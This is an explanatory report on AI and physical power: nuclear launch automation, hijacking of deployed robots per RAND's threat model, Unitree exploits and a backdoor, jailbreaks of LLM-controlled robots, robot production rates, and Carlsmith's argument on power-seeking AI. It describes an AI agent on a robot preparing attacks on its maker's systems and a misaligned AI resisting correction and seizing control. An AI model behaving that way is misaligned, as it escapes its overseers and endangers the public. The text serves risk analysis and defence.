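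Nuclear forces used automation long before modern AI. In 1983, a Soviet computer system reported an American missile launch, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) explain in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that if the system detected a nuclear attack and could not contact the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a more junior official, who still had to make the final decision.

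Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a government might automate its nuclear weapons to threaten others. A threat to start a nuclear war is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation and break a strong taboo. Automation could make the threat more credible by taking away the leader's chance to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on British members of parliament and the general public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on any NATO country that helps. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when it was automated.

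A real government would have better reasons to be sceptical than the survey's respondents, since it could not easily check that Russia had given up its ability to cancel the attack. But the finding does suggest a motive for automation other than speed, which is to make threats more convincing. This motive is dangerous because a threat is most convincing when nobody can stop the launch, and a mistake would then be impossible to correct.

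AI that only gives advice could still contribute to a nuclear war. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could speed up escalation, reinforce leaders' blind spots and overload them with information during a crisis. Requiring a person to authorise the launch does not prevent any of this. Petrov had his own reasons to doubt the computer, and an officer today might find it harder to doubt a system that is nearly always right and can explain its conclusion fluently.

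A chapter by Maas, Matteucci and Cooke compares the dangers of armed drone swarms and of the use of AI alongside nuclear weapons, using a threshold of at least one million deaths across several regions. They think swarms are unlikely to reach it soon, because existing weapons of mass destruction are cheaper for the purpose, and they see much more potential for catastrophe in the nuclear case. Their judgement about swarms depends on production limits and costs, so it could change if robots became very cheap to make in large numbers. That change would not affect their judgement about nuclear weapons, since the warheads already exist.

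## Taking control of robots already in use

Someone could acquire a robot force without factories or a defence budget by taking over machines that other people have bought. Many of those machines are already in homes and warehouses and on city streets, so whoever controlled them would be able to act physically in those places.

### RAND's argument

Vermeer and colleagues set out this danger in September 2025. They describe robots as the arms and legs of a body whose brain could eventually be an AI system. Their argument has four steps:

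1. Robots spread until they far outnumber the officials whose job is to protect the public from them.
2. Many robots share software, so one flaw or one malicious update can reach a large number at once.
3. A hostile state, a criminal group or a misaligned AI takes control of that software.
4. AGI then directs the robots, which can pursue the attacker's aim in whatever surroundings they happen to be in.

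The last step matters because steering robots takes a lot of labour. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, notes in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. Someone who hijacked 10,000 humanoids today would struggle to find enough operators, but AGI could do the work of all those operators.

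Vermeer and colleagues compare a hijacked robot to a corrupt employee, since both are already past the locked door. They leave out robots that an enemy state builds for war, and sort the remaining threats by attacker and severity:

| | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Stalking leaders, key staff and their families | A sustained campaign of violence | An insurgency by people, AI and robots | General warfare by people, AI and robots |
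| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
| Individuals | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty attack | None listed |

The table has no separate row for a misaligned AGI, but the paper groups it with hostile states as capable of organising attacks on the largest scale. Most of the table describes serious crime, which a working state can survive.

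The paper's main example of a catastrophe is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks nearby. Other vehicles block the highways to keep emergency services out, and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of the country's container shipping. Repairs might be slow, because people would no longer trust robots and there might be too few trained workers to replace them.

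Parts of this attack are beyond today's machines. Someone would have to obtain the explosives and load them, and American freight trains still have human crews. Blocking roads is much more plausible. The robotaxi company Waymo has over 900 cars in Los Angeles, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* ("4 million trips a month?") (Herger, 2026). Ten stopped cars can close a ten-lane highway, so a few dozen in the right places could seriously delay fire engines. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stalled at junctions without any attack.

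Even the full attack would not be a robot takeover, because controlling a country takes machines that keep working for months while people try to stop them, and blowing up fuel tanks takes only a few hours. The port example is better evidence that hijacked robots could cause a disaster than that they could control a country.

Vermeer and colleagues still expect robots to do more good than harm in most contexts, and think existing security practices could reduce the risks if companies applied them properly. They are most concerned about a robot that can move freely, use its hands well and run AGI on its own computer.

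### How many robots there are

Factories had a record 5 million robots in operation in 2025, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports about 2 million in China, roughly 4.5 times as many as in Japan, which has the second most. This implies that Japan has about 450,000 and that the United States has fewer, less than a tenth of the total.

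Household robots are far more numerous. Companies sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, mostly for domestic chores, and almost 250,000 professional service robots, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. The IFR's figures cover only the 238 suppliers in its sample, so the true totals are probably higher.

The number of civilian drones is less certain. Americans have registered roughly 800,000 with the Federal Aviation Administration, but the lightest hobby drones do not need to be registered.

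Self-driving cars are still rare. Waymo had about 4,000 in October 2026, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. Millions of privately owned cars can also steer and brake under software control and receive updates over the internet. Their owners are supposed to supervise them, but a malicious update might stop them from taking over.

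The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty and roughly 700,000 police officers, or 2 million in total. One year's sales of consumer robots come to 17 machines for each of these people, but most of the machines are vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, and they are spread around the world.

### Why estimates of humanoid numbers differ

Humanoids are the closest match for a human soldier or police officer, but nobody knows exactly how many exist. The table shows three research firms' estimates of worldwide shipments for the first half of 2026. It also shows shipments by AgiBot, the largest maker.

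| Research firm | All humanoids | AgiBot | Other makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 10,700 |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | 9,700 | Over 12,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Over 8,600 | About 16,000 |

The figures come from TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026), Counterpoint Research (2026) and Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). Smart Analytics Global and IDC report nearly the same figure for AgiBot, so almost all of the difference between their totals comes from their figures for other makers.

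Chinese industry bodies give much higher numbers. One alliance counted over 30,000 humanoid robots from Chinese makers alone, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 put China's shipments at over 40,000. The committee released the figure at a robot trade conference as evidence that the industry had moved past small trials. Industry bodies have an obvious interest in high counts, though they may also know of small makers that foreign analysts miss.

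Different definitions probably explain much of the disagreement between counts of humanoid robots. For 2025, IDC counted about 18,000, including what Tarre (2026) calls semi-humanoid designs, while Omdia counted about 13,000. The IFR counted only about 7,000, because it required a height of over 140 centimetres and left out robots for research and entertainment. The definition greatly affects AgiBot's count, since only 1,300 of the 5,200 humanoids it shipped that year were full-size, according to CGTN (2026).

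The research firms' figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026 add up to between 32,000 and 43,000 humanoids. That is about one for every 50 or 60 American soldiers and police officers, and most of the robots are in China. IDC's 77.9 per cent figure for China is the share of robots shipped there, whoever made them, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) ("Global humanoid shipments near 25,000 in the first half, with 19,000 in China alone"). If that is right, only about 5,500 went to the rest of the world in those six months.

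Few of these humanoids do ordinary work. Counterpoint Research found that over 60 per cent of shipments were for entertainment, research or collecting training data, compared with 13 per cent for manufacturing and 5 per cent for warehouses and logistics. TechNode (2026) reported an estimate from Smart Analytics Global that seems to contradict this, with over 70 per cent going to industrial and commercial uses. The firm may count robots that companies rent out for shows as commercial.

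### What hijacked robots could physically do

The running times below are typical for current machines, though individual models vary.

| Type | What it could do | Time without charging | How alike the software is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Injure people or wreck goods within its reach, but not leave its base | No limit on mains power | Several large makers, with many machines on closed networks |
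| Household robot | Film people and map their homes | One to three hours | Each brand usually updates its machines centrally |
| Warehouse robot | Block aisles, ram shelves or stop deliveries | Several hours | Varies by maker, but often the same across one site |
| Small civilian drone | Follow people, crash into them or carry a light load | 20 to 45 minutes | Similar across much of the market, because one Chinese company, DJI, dominates it |
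| Robotaxi | Ram people, block roads or trap passengers | Several hours of driving | Nearly identical across one company's fleet |
| Humanoid | Walk, film, knock people over and carry light objects | About two hours | Often shared between one maker's models |

Shared software is most worrying for robotaxis and humanoids. AgiBot and Unitree together shipped about three-quarters of the humanoids in Counterpoint Research's count, so an attacker could reach most of those robots by compromising only two companies.

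Many humanoids would be poor fighters. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said they are fragile and need highly structured surroundings (Chan, 2026, *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*). A robot that can do a backflip on stage might still fail to get through a cluttered flat.

A count of robots therefore overstates usable force, and a rough calculation shows by how much:

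F = N × m × c × p

where F is the number of robots an attacker could use, N is the total, m is the share made by the compromised company, c is the share switched on and charged, and p is the share able to do serious harm where they are. Suppose a country has 100,000 humanoids, many more than any country outside China has now. If m is 40 per cent, c is 50 per cent and p is 20 per cent, the attacker has 4,000. If the robots spend as long charging as working, only about 2,000 are active at any time after the first few hours. They are also scattered across the country, and their owners can cut off the electricity.

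These percentages are invented, and the right ones depend on the attacker's aim. Nearly every moving robotaxi could help to jam a city, but hardly any current robot could hold a government building. The calculation also leaves out panic. If 4,000 robots attacked people, owners might switch off the other 96,000, and a country that relied on them for deliveries or care would suffer much more harm than the attack itself caused.

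### What security researchers have shown

Researchers have repeatedly taken control of commercial robots. On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that the flaw gave an attacker within wireless range complete control of two four-legged models and two humanoids. An official vulnerability record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027*, lists all four models and rates the flaw's severity at 7.3 out of 10.

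Makris and Finisterre said that an infected robot could find and infect others nearby without human help. But their published demonstration only restarted a robot, and *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the spread as a possibility. Better evidence came in August 2026, when the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed new flaws in Unitree's G1 humanoid and showed how one compromised G1 could attack another. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, notes that Laflamme tested this on just two robots in the same room, so nobody knows how far such an attack would spread in practice.

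How far an infection spreads depends on how close together the robots are. Suppose each infected robot infects R others on average. If R is below 1, each initial infection leads to 1/(1 − R) infected robots in total, which is two if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the infection can keep growing until it runs out of robots within range. It might reach all 50 humanoids in a warehouse, but a humanoid alone in a laboratory would have no others to infect. Such an infection is a serious danger to one building, but it would not easily spread across a country unless infected robots travelled between sites.

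RAND's scenario of a single update needs more than the flaws disclosed in September 2025 and August 2026 provided, such as control of the servers that send software to every robot. However, Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that researchers had found an undisclosed backdoor in an earlier Unitree robot. Unitree said its newer models were unaffected. An American congressman called the backdoor intentional, but Makris was unsure whether Unitree's security failures were deliberate or careless.

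*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) found that a G1 sent sensor data to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator, even though nobody had hacked it. An AI agent that the researchers ran on the robot also gathered information about the manufacturer's systems and prepared to attack them. A humanoid could therefore be used for spying or hacking even if it never touched anyone.

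Unitree's robots get so much attention partly because they are cheap and easy to buy, so their record does not show that other makers' robots are safer. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) found ten serious vulnerabilities in Unitree's Go2 robot dog, a model that a British police force had begun testing. But Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues called the overall security design of Unitree's G1 the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, which suggests that weak security is common across the industry.

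Unitree has become quicker to respond. In 2025 it stopped answering Makris and Finisterre, and did not announce that it had completed most of the fixes until the two researchers had gone public. In 2026 it worked with Laflamme and fixed the flaw in its online service within about two months. The flaws in the robot's own software will take longer to fix. Meanwhile, an attacker who exploited them could switch off collision detection on a robot weighing about 40 kilograms.

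### Language models controlling robots

An attacker might be able to control a robot that takes instructions from a language model by prompting it, without hacking into it. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried to prompt three such systems into dangerous behaviour: a self-driving system, a wheeled robot and a Go2 robot dog. Their success rate was often 100%. The safety training that stops chatbots from giving harmful advice did not reliably prevent these robots from behaving dangerously.

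Getting a model to agree to a job is much easier than getting it to do the job well. In October 2025, the AI company Andon Labs tested language models on household errands using a robot vacuum cleaner. The best model completed 40 per cent of the tasks, compared with 95 per cent for people. Models have improved greatly since then, so the gap may be smaller now, but a robot's hardware, such as the strength of its hands and the size of its battery, still limits what any model can do with it.

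Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots with powerful onboard computers, but an AI system running in a data centre could also direct simpler robots over a network. Defenders could stop these robots by cutting the connection, whereas a robot that carried its own AGI would keep going until its battery ran out.

### RAND's proposed safeguards

Vermeer and colleagues suggest three layers of protection. Designers should make robots fail safely, security rules should make them hard to hijack, and laws should restrict the most dangerous combinations of abilities. Their possible measures include:

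- using narrow AI to control mobile robots and banning AGI from that role
- installing updates only while a robot is at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station
- blocking wireless signals except from authorised controllers
- limiting speed, strength and range of movement to what the job requires
- giving robots a safe shutdown mode and keeping them away from sites such as oil refineries
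- banning armed civilian robots, and banning robots altogether from places such as military command centres

Wired updates would make it harder to hijack a robot while it was working, but they would not stop a malicious update that came from the manufacturer, because the charging station would accept it as genuine. Sending each update to a few robots first would help catch a malicious one that caused trouble immediately, but a careful attacker could delay its effects until a set date.

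A remote shutdown signal would provide the selective off switch that players wanted in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, but attackers could steal the means of sending it. The signal is probably worth that risk, because an attacker who can only stop robots is less dangerous than one who can steer them, unless hospitals and food suppliers depend on the robots.

Limiting what robots can do is the most reliable protection, because an attacker who takes control of a robot without hands cannot make it handle objects. It is also the most expensive, since buyers want humanoids for their ability to do many different jobs. Vermeer and colleagues accept that few, if any, broad restrictions would avoid economic costs, and that rules would be hard to enforce on so many machines. They want governments to start now, while changing the designs is still fairly cheap. There are few humanoids outside China,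 which supports their argument, because most of the robots that would have to follow such rules have not been built yet.

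## How fast robots could build more robots

Holding a country by force would take far more capable robots than anyone has now, so the risk of a robot takeover depends partly on how quickly factories could make them. If robots could do all the work of making robots, including mining the materials and building the factories, each new robot would add to the workforce that makes the next ones. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) use the term "industrial explosion" for the rapidly accelerating growth that could follow. They call their paper, *The Industrial Explosion*, "a rough research note" and warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

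### The three stages

Davidson and Hadshar expect people to do most of the physical work at first, with AI directing them. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch each task and give advice. They multiply three gains: a factor of 2 from bringing ordinary workers closer to the standard of the best, 3 from running every firm as well as the top firms, and 2 from office workers moving into manual jobs after AI takes over their old ones. The product is 12, which they round to about 10.

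The factor of 3 for better-run firms looks too high. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of essays by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, cites American data in which a factory at the 90th percentile gets about 50 per cent more from the same inputs than an average one. Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of such gaps, because the rest come from things like location, pricing and measurement error. If better management raised output by 20 per cent, the total gain would be about fivefold. Commenting on *The Industrial Explosion*, David Manheim made the opposite criticism, that the best workers may be many times better than the average. Either way, the gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. The extra output would also need extra materials and machines.

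In the next stage, robots would gradually replace human workers until machines could do every job in the supply chain. Mines, smelters, parts factories and assembly lines would together produce more of all the machines they use, without any single robot copying itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoids, because most existing equipment is built for human hands.

The final stage is the most speculative. Small objects are quicker to build than large ones, so engineers might design ever smaller machines, down to the scale of atoms. Davidson and Hadshar note that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and suggest that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. But nobody knows how to build a machine that does what a fruit fly does. They also extend past cost trends to the point where robots use 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth. The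 most aggressive version gives a doubling time of less than a second, an absurd result that shows how unreliable these trends are when extended that far.

### Why physical growth would lag behind AI

Davidson and Hadshar expect this growth to start after AI has begun to speed up its own development, because mental work is easier to automate than physical work. Records of how people do office work already exist, while data on physical work is expensive to collect. Software also avoids many of the practical problems of physical work.

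They expect physical growth to be slower too. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, but robot technology may take one to four years to double. The difference in copying speed is even bigger. A company that has trained a powerful model can soon run millions of copies, whereas a company with a perfect humanoid design would need years to make its first million robots.

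For a while, extremely capable AI systems could have very few robots to control, so they would still depend on people for most physical work.

### How long the first doubling might take

The most recent doubling of the world's factory robots took six years, according to Davidson and Hadshar. But that growth depended on how many robots companies wanted to buy, so it is a poor guide to how fast robots could multiply if they made one another. The paper estimates this in two ways.

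One estimate starts from the value American manufacturing adds each year, which is about half the value of its buildings and machines. At that rate, the sector could double in about two years if it made only more factories and machines. Better management by AI might reduce this to a year or less.

The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and matched the best human workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years to allow for building new factories, then shorten it to about a year or less because AI would make design and office work cheaper. They settle on about a year in the main text but conclude with "a few years" in the appendix.

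Binder's estimate has a firmer basis. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and data on the equipment each one needs. Binder uses these to calculate the fastest the whole system could reproduce itself if robots and AI replaced all the workers. With today's production methods, it could double about once a year if it reinvested everything. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) puts the doubling time at 20 months if it reinvested half.

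The start would be slower, because today's economy makes many consumer goods and relatively few machine tools. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that energy output would take about four years to double after full automation and about two more to double again. The number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions in the first few years. All these estimates start from the day when machines can do every job in the supply chain, and nobody knows when that will be.

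### From 100,000 robots to a billion

If the doubling time stays the same, the number of robots after t years is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the number at the start and T is the doubling time in years. Going from 100,000 robots to a billion is a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13.3 doublings. At one year each, that takes 13.3 years. The starting figure is realistic for humanoids, since companies shipped over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to a Counterpoint Research count in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

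Growth could also speed up as manufacturers gain experience. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same factories and materials can produce twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar looked at how many times production had to double in other industries before costs halved. It took about three doublings for the economy as a whole, and they think one to five is likely for robots.

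If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three take a year each, then the next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and so on. Reaching a billion robots would then take 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + 0.08, or about 5.7 years. The table shows the time required under other assumptions.

| First doubling takes | Growth never speeds up | Growth rate doubles every 5 doublings | Every 3 doublings | Every doubling |
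|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13.3 years | 8.3 years | 5.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 2 years | 26.6 years | 16.6 years | 11.4 years | 4.0 years |
| 6 years | 79.7 years | 49.9 years | 34.2 years | 12.0 years |

The first doubling time matters as much as the learning rate. If the first doubling takes six years, as the last one did, reaching a billion robots would take 34 years even at the middle learning rate. The range of one to five doublings may also be too optimistic, because some of the chemical, energy and farming industries in the paper's data needed ten to halve their costs. At that rate, reaching a billion robots would take 11.6 years if the first doubling took one year.

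### How well robots do factory work

By 2026 robots could do only some narrow factory jobs very well. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports results from the companies involved. One robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics factory without an error. A robot of the same model tapped holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds each, while a worker took about 18. In clothing factories, robots made by the Chinese company Aitu separated pieces of one type of fabric correctly 97 per cent of the time.

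Aitu's robots are accurate but slow. Its chief executive put their efficiency at 20 to 30 per cent of a person's, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026) ("Humanoid robots enter factories at only 30 per cent of human efficiency?"). Running day and night, such a robot would do only 60 to 90 per cent of the work that one person does in an eight-hour shift. Davidson and Hadshar assumed 600 per cent in their payback calculation. At Aitu's efficiency, their $100,000 robot would take about three to four years to pay for itself instead of five months, not counting repairs. Aitu expects its own robot to pay for itself in about 18 months, which implies a much lower price.

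A success rate of 97 per cent is also too low for a long process that nobody supervises. If a job has 100 steps and each one succeeds 97 per cent of the time, the whole job succeeds about 5 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. Robots can sometimes retry a failed step, but only if they notice the failure and have not ruined the part.

Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that humanoids could not yet run a whole production process without people. He expects companies to spend 2026 to 2028 proving that robots can do individual jobs, and to start using them across several linked jobs between 2028 and 2030. Engineers at a Zeekr car factory took humanoids back to the laboratory for more adjustment after training on the factory floor. Even driving a screw is still difficult, because the robot has to line up the thread and cope with parts that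 are slightly the wrong size.

Hands are a particular problem. In September, Tesla was building several hundred Optimus humanoids a week, but their hands broke, suppliers could not keep up and the AI could not generalise to new tasks (Lambert, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, 2026). The following month, Elon Musk delayed customer deliveries to late 2027, citing the hands, durability and AI (Lambert, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, 2026).

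Robots also need much more data on physical work. The American company Figure reported that its humanoids completed 56 per cent of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9 per cent for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour. This suggests that more data could improve robots quickly. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, calls the result progress but notes that dependable housework is still some way off. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* ("Optimus starts production, but Musk cools expectations for humanoids"), reports that Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks.

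Researchers disagree about whether robots are held back more by their bodies or their software. In the conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR leans towards software, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee puts more weight on hands, reliability and the cost of repairs. If Cotra is right, a software update could suddenly make many existing robots useful, but if Lee is right, manufacturers would have to design better machines and replace the old ones. Tesla's experience suggests that both software and hardware are still serious problems.

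### Parts, materials, energy and permits

The most optimistic estimates of production assume that robots can be manufactured like cars. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, notes that the world makes about 90 million cars a year, with a total weight of roughly 135 billion kilograms. If car factories could turn half that weight into 80-kilogram robots, they would make over 800 million a year. Todd thinks the conversion might take less than five years if robots could replace human workers. Without converting car factories, going from 10,000 to a billion robots a year would take about 17 years, even if output doubled every year.

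Weight is a poor guide to how hard something is to make. A reader of Todd's essay objected that robots need many small, precise joints and a long chain of specialist suppliers, and guessed that getting from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. Todd accepted that a particular part could hold up production, and asked people who know about manufacturing for advice.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) found that cameras, batteries and most other humanoid robot components are plentiful. The tightest limit on production is the supply of precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's speed into the force needed to move a limb. A humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 of them. Even if every reducer the world makes went into humanoids, they would supply only about 500,000 robots a year.

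Reducer makers can expand, but this takes time. Denain and Rivière think that if robots became extremely useful at the end of 2027, output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Wartime production gives some support for such rapid growth. In the Second World War, American fighter plane output went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold a year.

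Even 10 million a year is about a hundredth of Todd's figure of a billion. Denain and Rivière assume people run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots building robots. Their estimate therefore describes the years before an industrial explosion, when robots are still too few to speed up their own production much. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than any in history.

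Rare earths are more of a political constraint than a physical one. Many robot motors use strong magnets made from these metals, and China refines most of the world's supply. In 2025, Musk said that Chinese export controls on magnets had affected Optimus. Such controls could slow robot production in the United States without slowing it in China.

Binder finds that scarcer metals would reduce growth only slightly, because mining is a small part of the economy. Energy is a bigger constraint. Building enough machines to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to solar power with batteries, or to nuclear power, would lengthen Binder's estimated doubling time from about 11 months to about a year and a half.

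Construction delays also set a limit that better machines cannot easily remove. In a simple model from Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gd)

where a is the growth rate without any delay and d is the delay in years before new equipment starts working. If machines could double every year without a delay, a two-year delay makes the doubling time two years. Making the machines twice as productive then cuts it to about 1.4 years, not one, because the new factories still take two years to build.

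Binder's faster estimates, in which redesigned production doubles every four to eight months, assume that AI removes all regulatory delays. This is a very strong assumption, because AI can fill in planning applications but cannot make governments approve them. However, a government in an arms race might waive the rules. Binder also argues that a ban in one country would push factories into another, and that countries without robots would fall behind.

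### Tasks that still need people

Many economists expect much slower growth, because an automated economy could still depend on a few jobs that machines cannot do. Jones and Tonetti (2026) call these jobs "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. In their model, even unlimited output of most tasks cannot make up for a shortage of the others. For example, a robot factory with unlimited motors makes nothing once its assembly line breaks down if it has no technicians to repair it.

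If AI continues past patterns of automation, the paper's model gives economic growth of only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060. The paper is preliminary and relies on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines have taken over, so the dates are very uncertain.

Binder replies that people freed from other jobs could do the remaining ones. If one task in 20 still needed people, output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That is a good argument for the early years, but 20-fold growth is only 4.3 doublings. The argument also assumes that people can move to where the work is. Lee points out that the remaining jobs would be scattered across mines, forests and crawl spaces around the world, and that many depend on knowledge nobody has written down.

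The two sides agree more than their forecasts suggest. Jones and Tonetti's explosion happens when machines take over the last weak links, and Binder accepts that growth could stay slow if full automation never happens. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the dispute largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Binder's calculation requires automation only in industries that help make more machines, so it doesn't depend on whether AI can replace babysitters or lawyers. A commenter on Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), rightly objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

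The factory evidence from 2026 supports the economists' view of the next few years, since robots still need people to supervise, repair and retrain them, but it is much weaker evidence about the 2030s. Lee thinks that once a humanoid has all the necessary abilities, it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are affordable and repairable. That fits the slower cases in the table, but Lee bases it mainly on the slow spread of self-driving cars and delivery robots, which were not used to build more of themselves.

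### How long people would have to stop it

A takeover would need fewer than a billion robots. The United States has about 2 million soldiers and police officers, so a few million capable robots under one command could be enough to threaten a large country. The table shows how long it would take to reach different numbers of robots, starting from 100,000. In the two columns where growth speeds up, the growth rate doubles each time the number of robots has doubled three times.

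| Number of robots | One-year doublings, no speeding up | First doubling takes one year, then growth speeds up | First doubling takes six years, then growth speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 4.3 years | 3.7 years | 22.0 years |
| 10 million | 6.6 years | 4.7 years | 28.0 years |
| 100 million | 10.0 years | 5.4 years | 32.2 years |
| 1 billion | 13.3 years | 5.7 years | 34.2 years |

If growth speeds up, robots remain fairly rare for most of the period. If the first doubling takes one year, there are only 10 million robots after 4.7 years, but a billion about a year later. A government that waited until robots were widespread would have very little time to set limits.

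Growth on this scale would be easy to see because of the mines, factories and power stations it would take. Todd puts an Optimus robot's power use at 0.3 kilowatts, while Binder assumes about 1 kilowatt per robot. A billion robots running continuously would therefore need 300 to 1,000 gigawatts, very roughly a tenth to a quarter of the world's current electricity output. A few million robots would be much easier to overlook, especially if their owners had bought them for ordinary work.

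Many people might not want to stop the growth in robot numbers, because the robots would make goods cheaper and their owners richer. The best time to slow or stop it would be the early years, while a few makers of gear reducers and magnets could still delay production and the robots still needed human technicians. Rules that slowed the growth might not prevent a takeover, because the people or AI systems controlling the existing robots could still misuse them.

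Slow robot growth would not protect against dangers that require few or no robots. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its risks sooner, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. Someone could use an AI system that is extremely good at software to attack the financial system long before robots can run a factory alone.

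## How AI systems could take power, and whether they would need robots

Most doubts about AI takeover concern the motive or the physical means. An AI system's reasons for seizing a country are less obvious than a general's or a president's, and it is harder to see how a program in a data centre could rule people it cannot touch.

### Why an AI system might seek power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) set out the argument one premise at a time. It concerns AI systems that can make and carry out plans, understand how power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

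| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Probability that all hold so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power against their designers' wishes are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
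| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith called these numbers unstable. Low and high guesses for each premise gave totals ranging from about 1 to 40 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised his own total to over 10 per cent. The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021, since companies already compete to sell AI agents that plan and act. If both were certain, the estimates for the other four would give a total of about 10 per cent.

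The third premise rests on how developers train these systems. They reward a model for outputs that score well, but they do not directly choose the aims it ends up with, and they cannot yet reliably determine what those aims are. Most mistaken aims would not endanger humanity as a whole. Carlsmith imagines an AI running an electricity grid that, in certain storms, supplies only one of the two towns it should. This fault is serious for the town left without power, but it would threaten nobody else unless the system also tried to stop people from correcting it.

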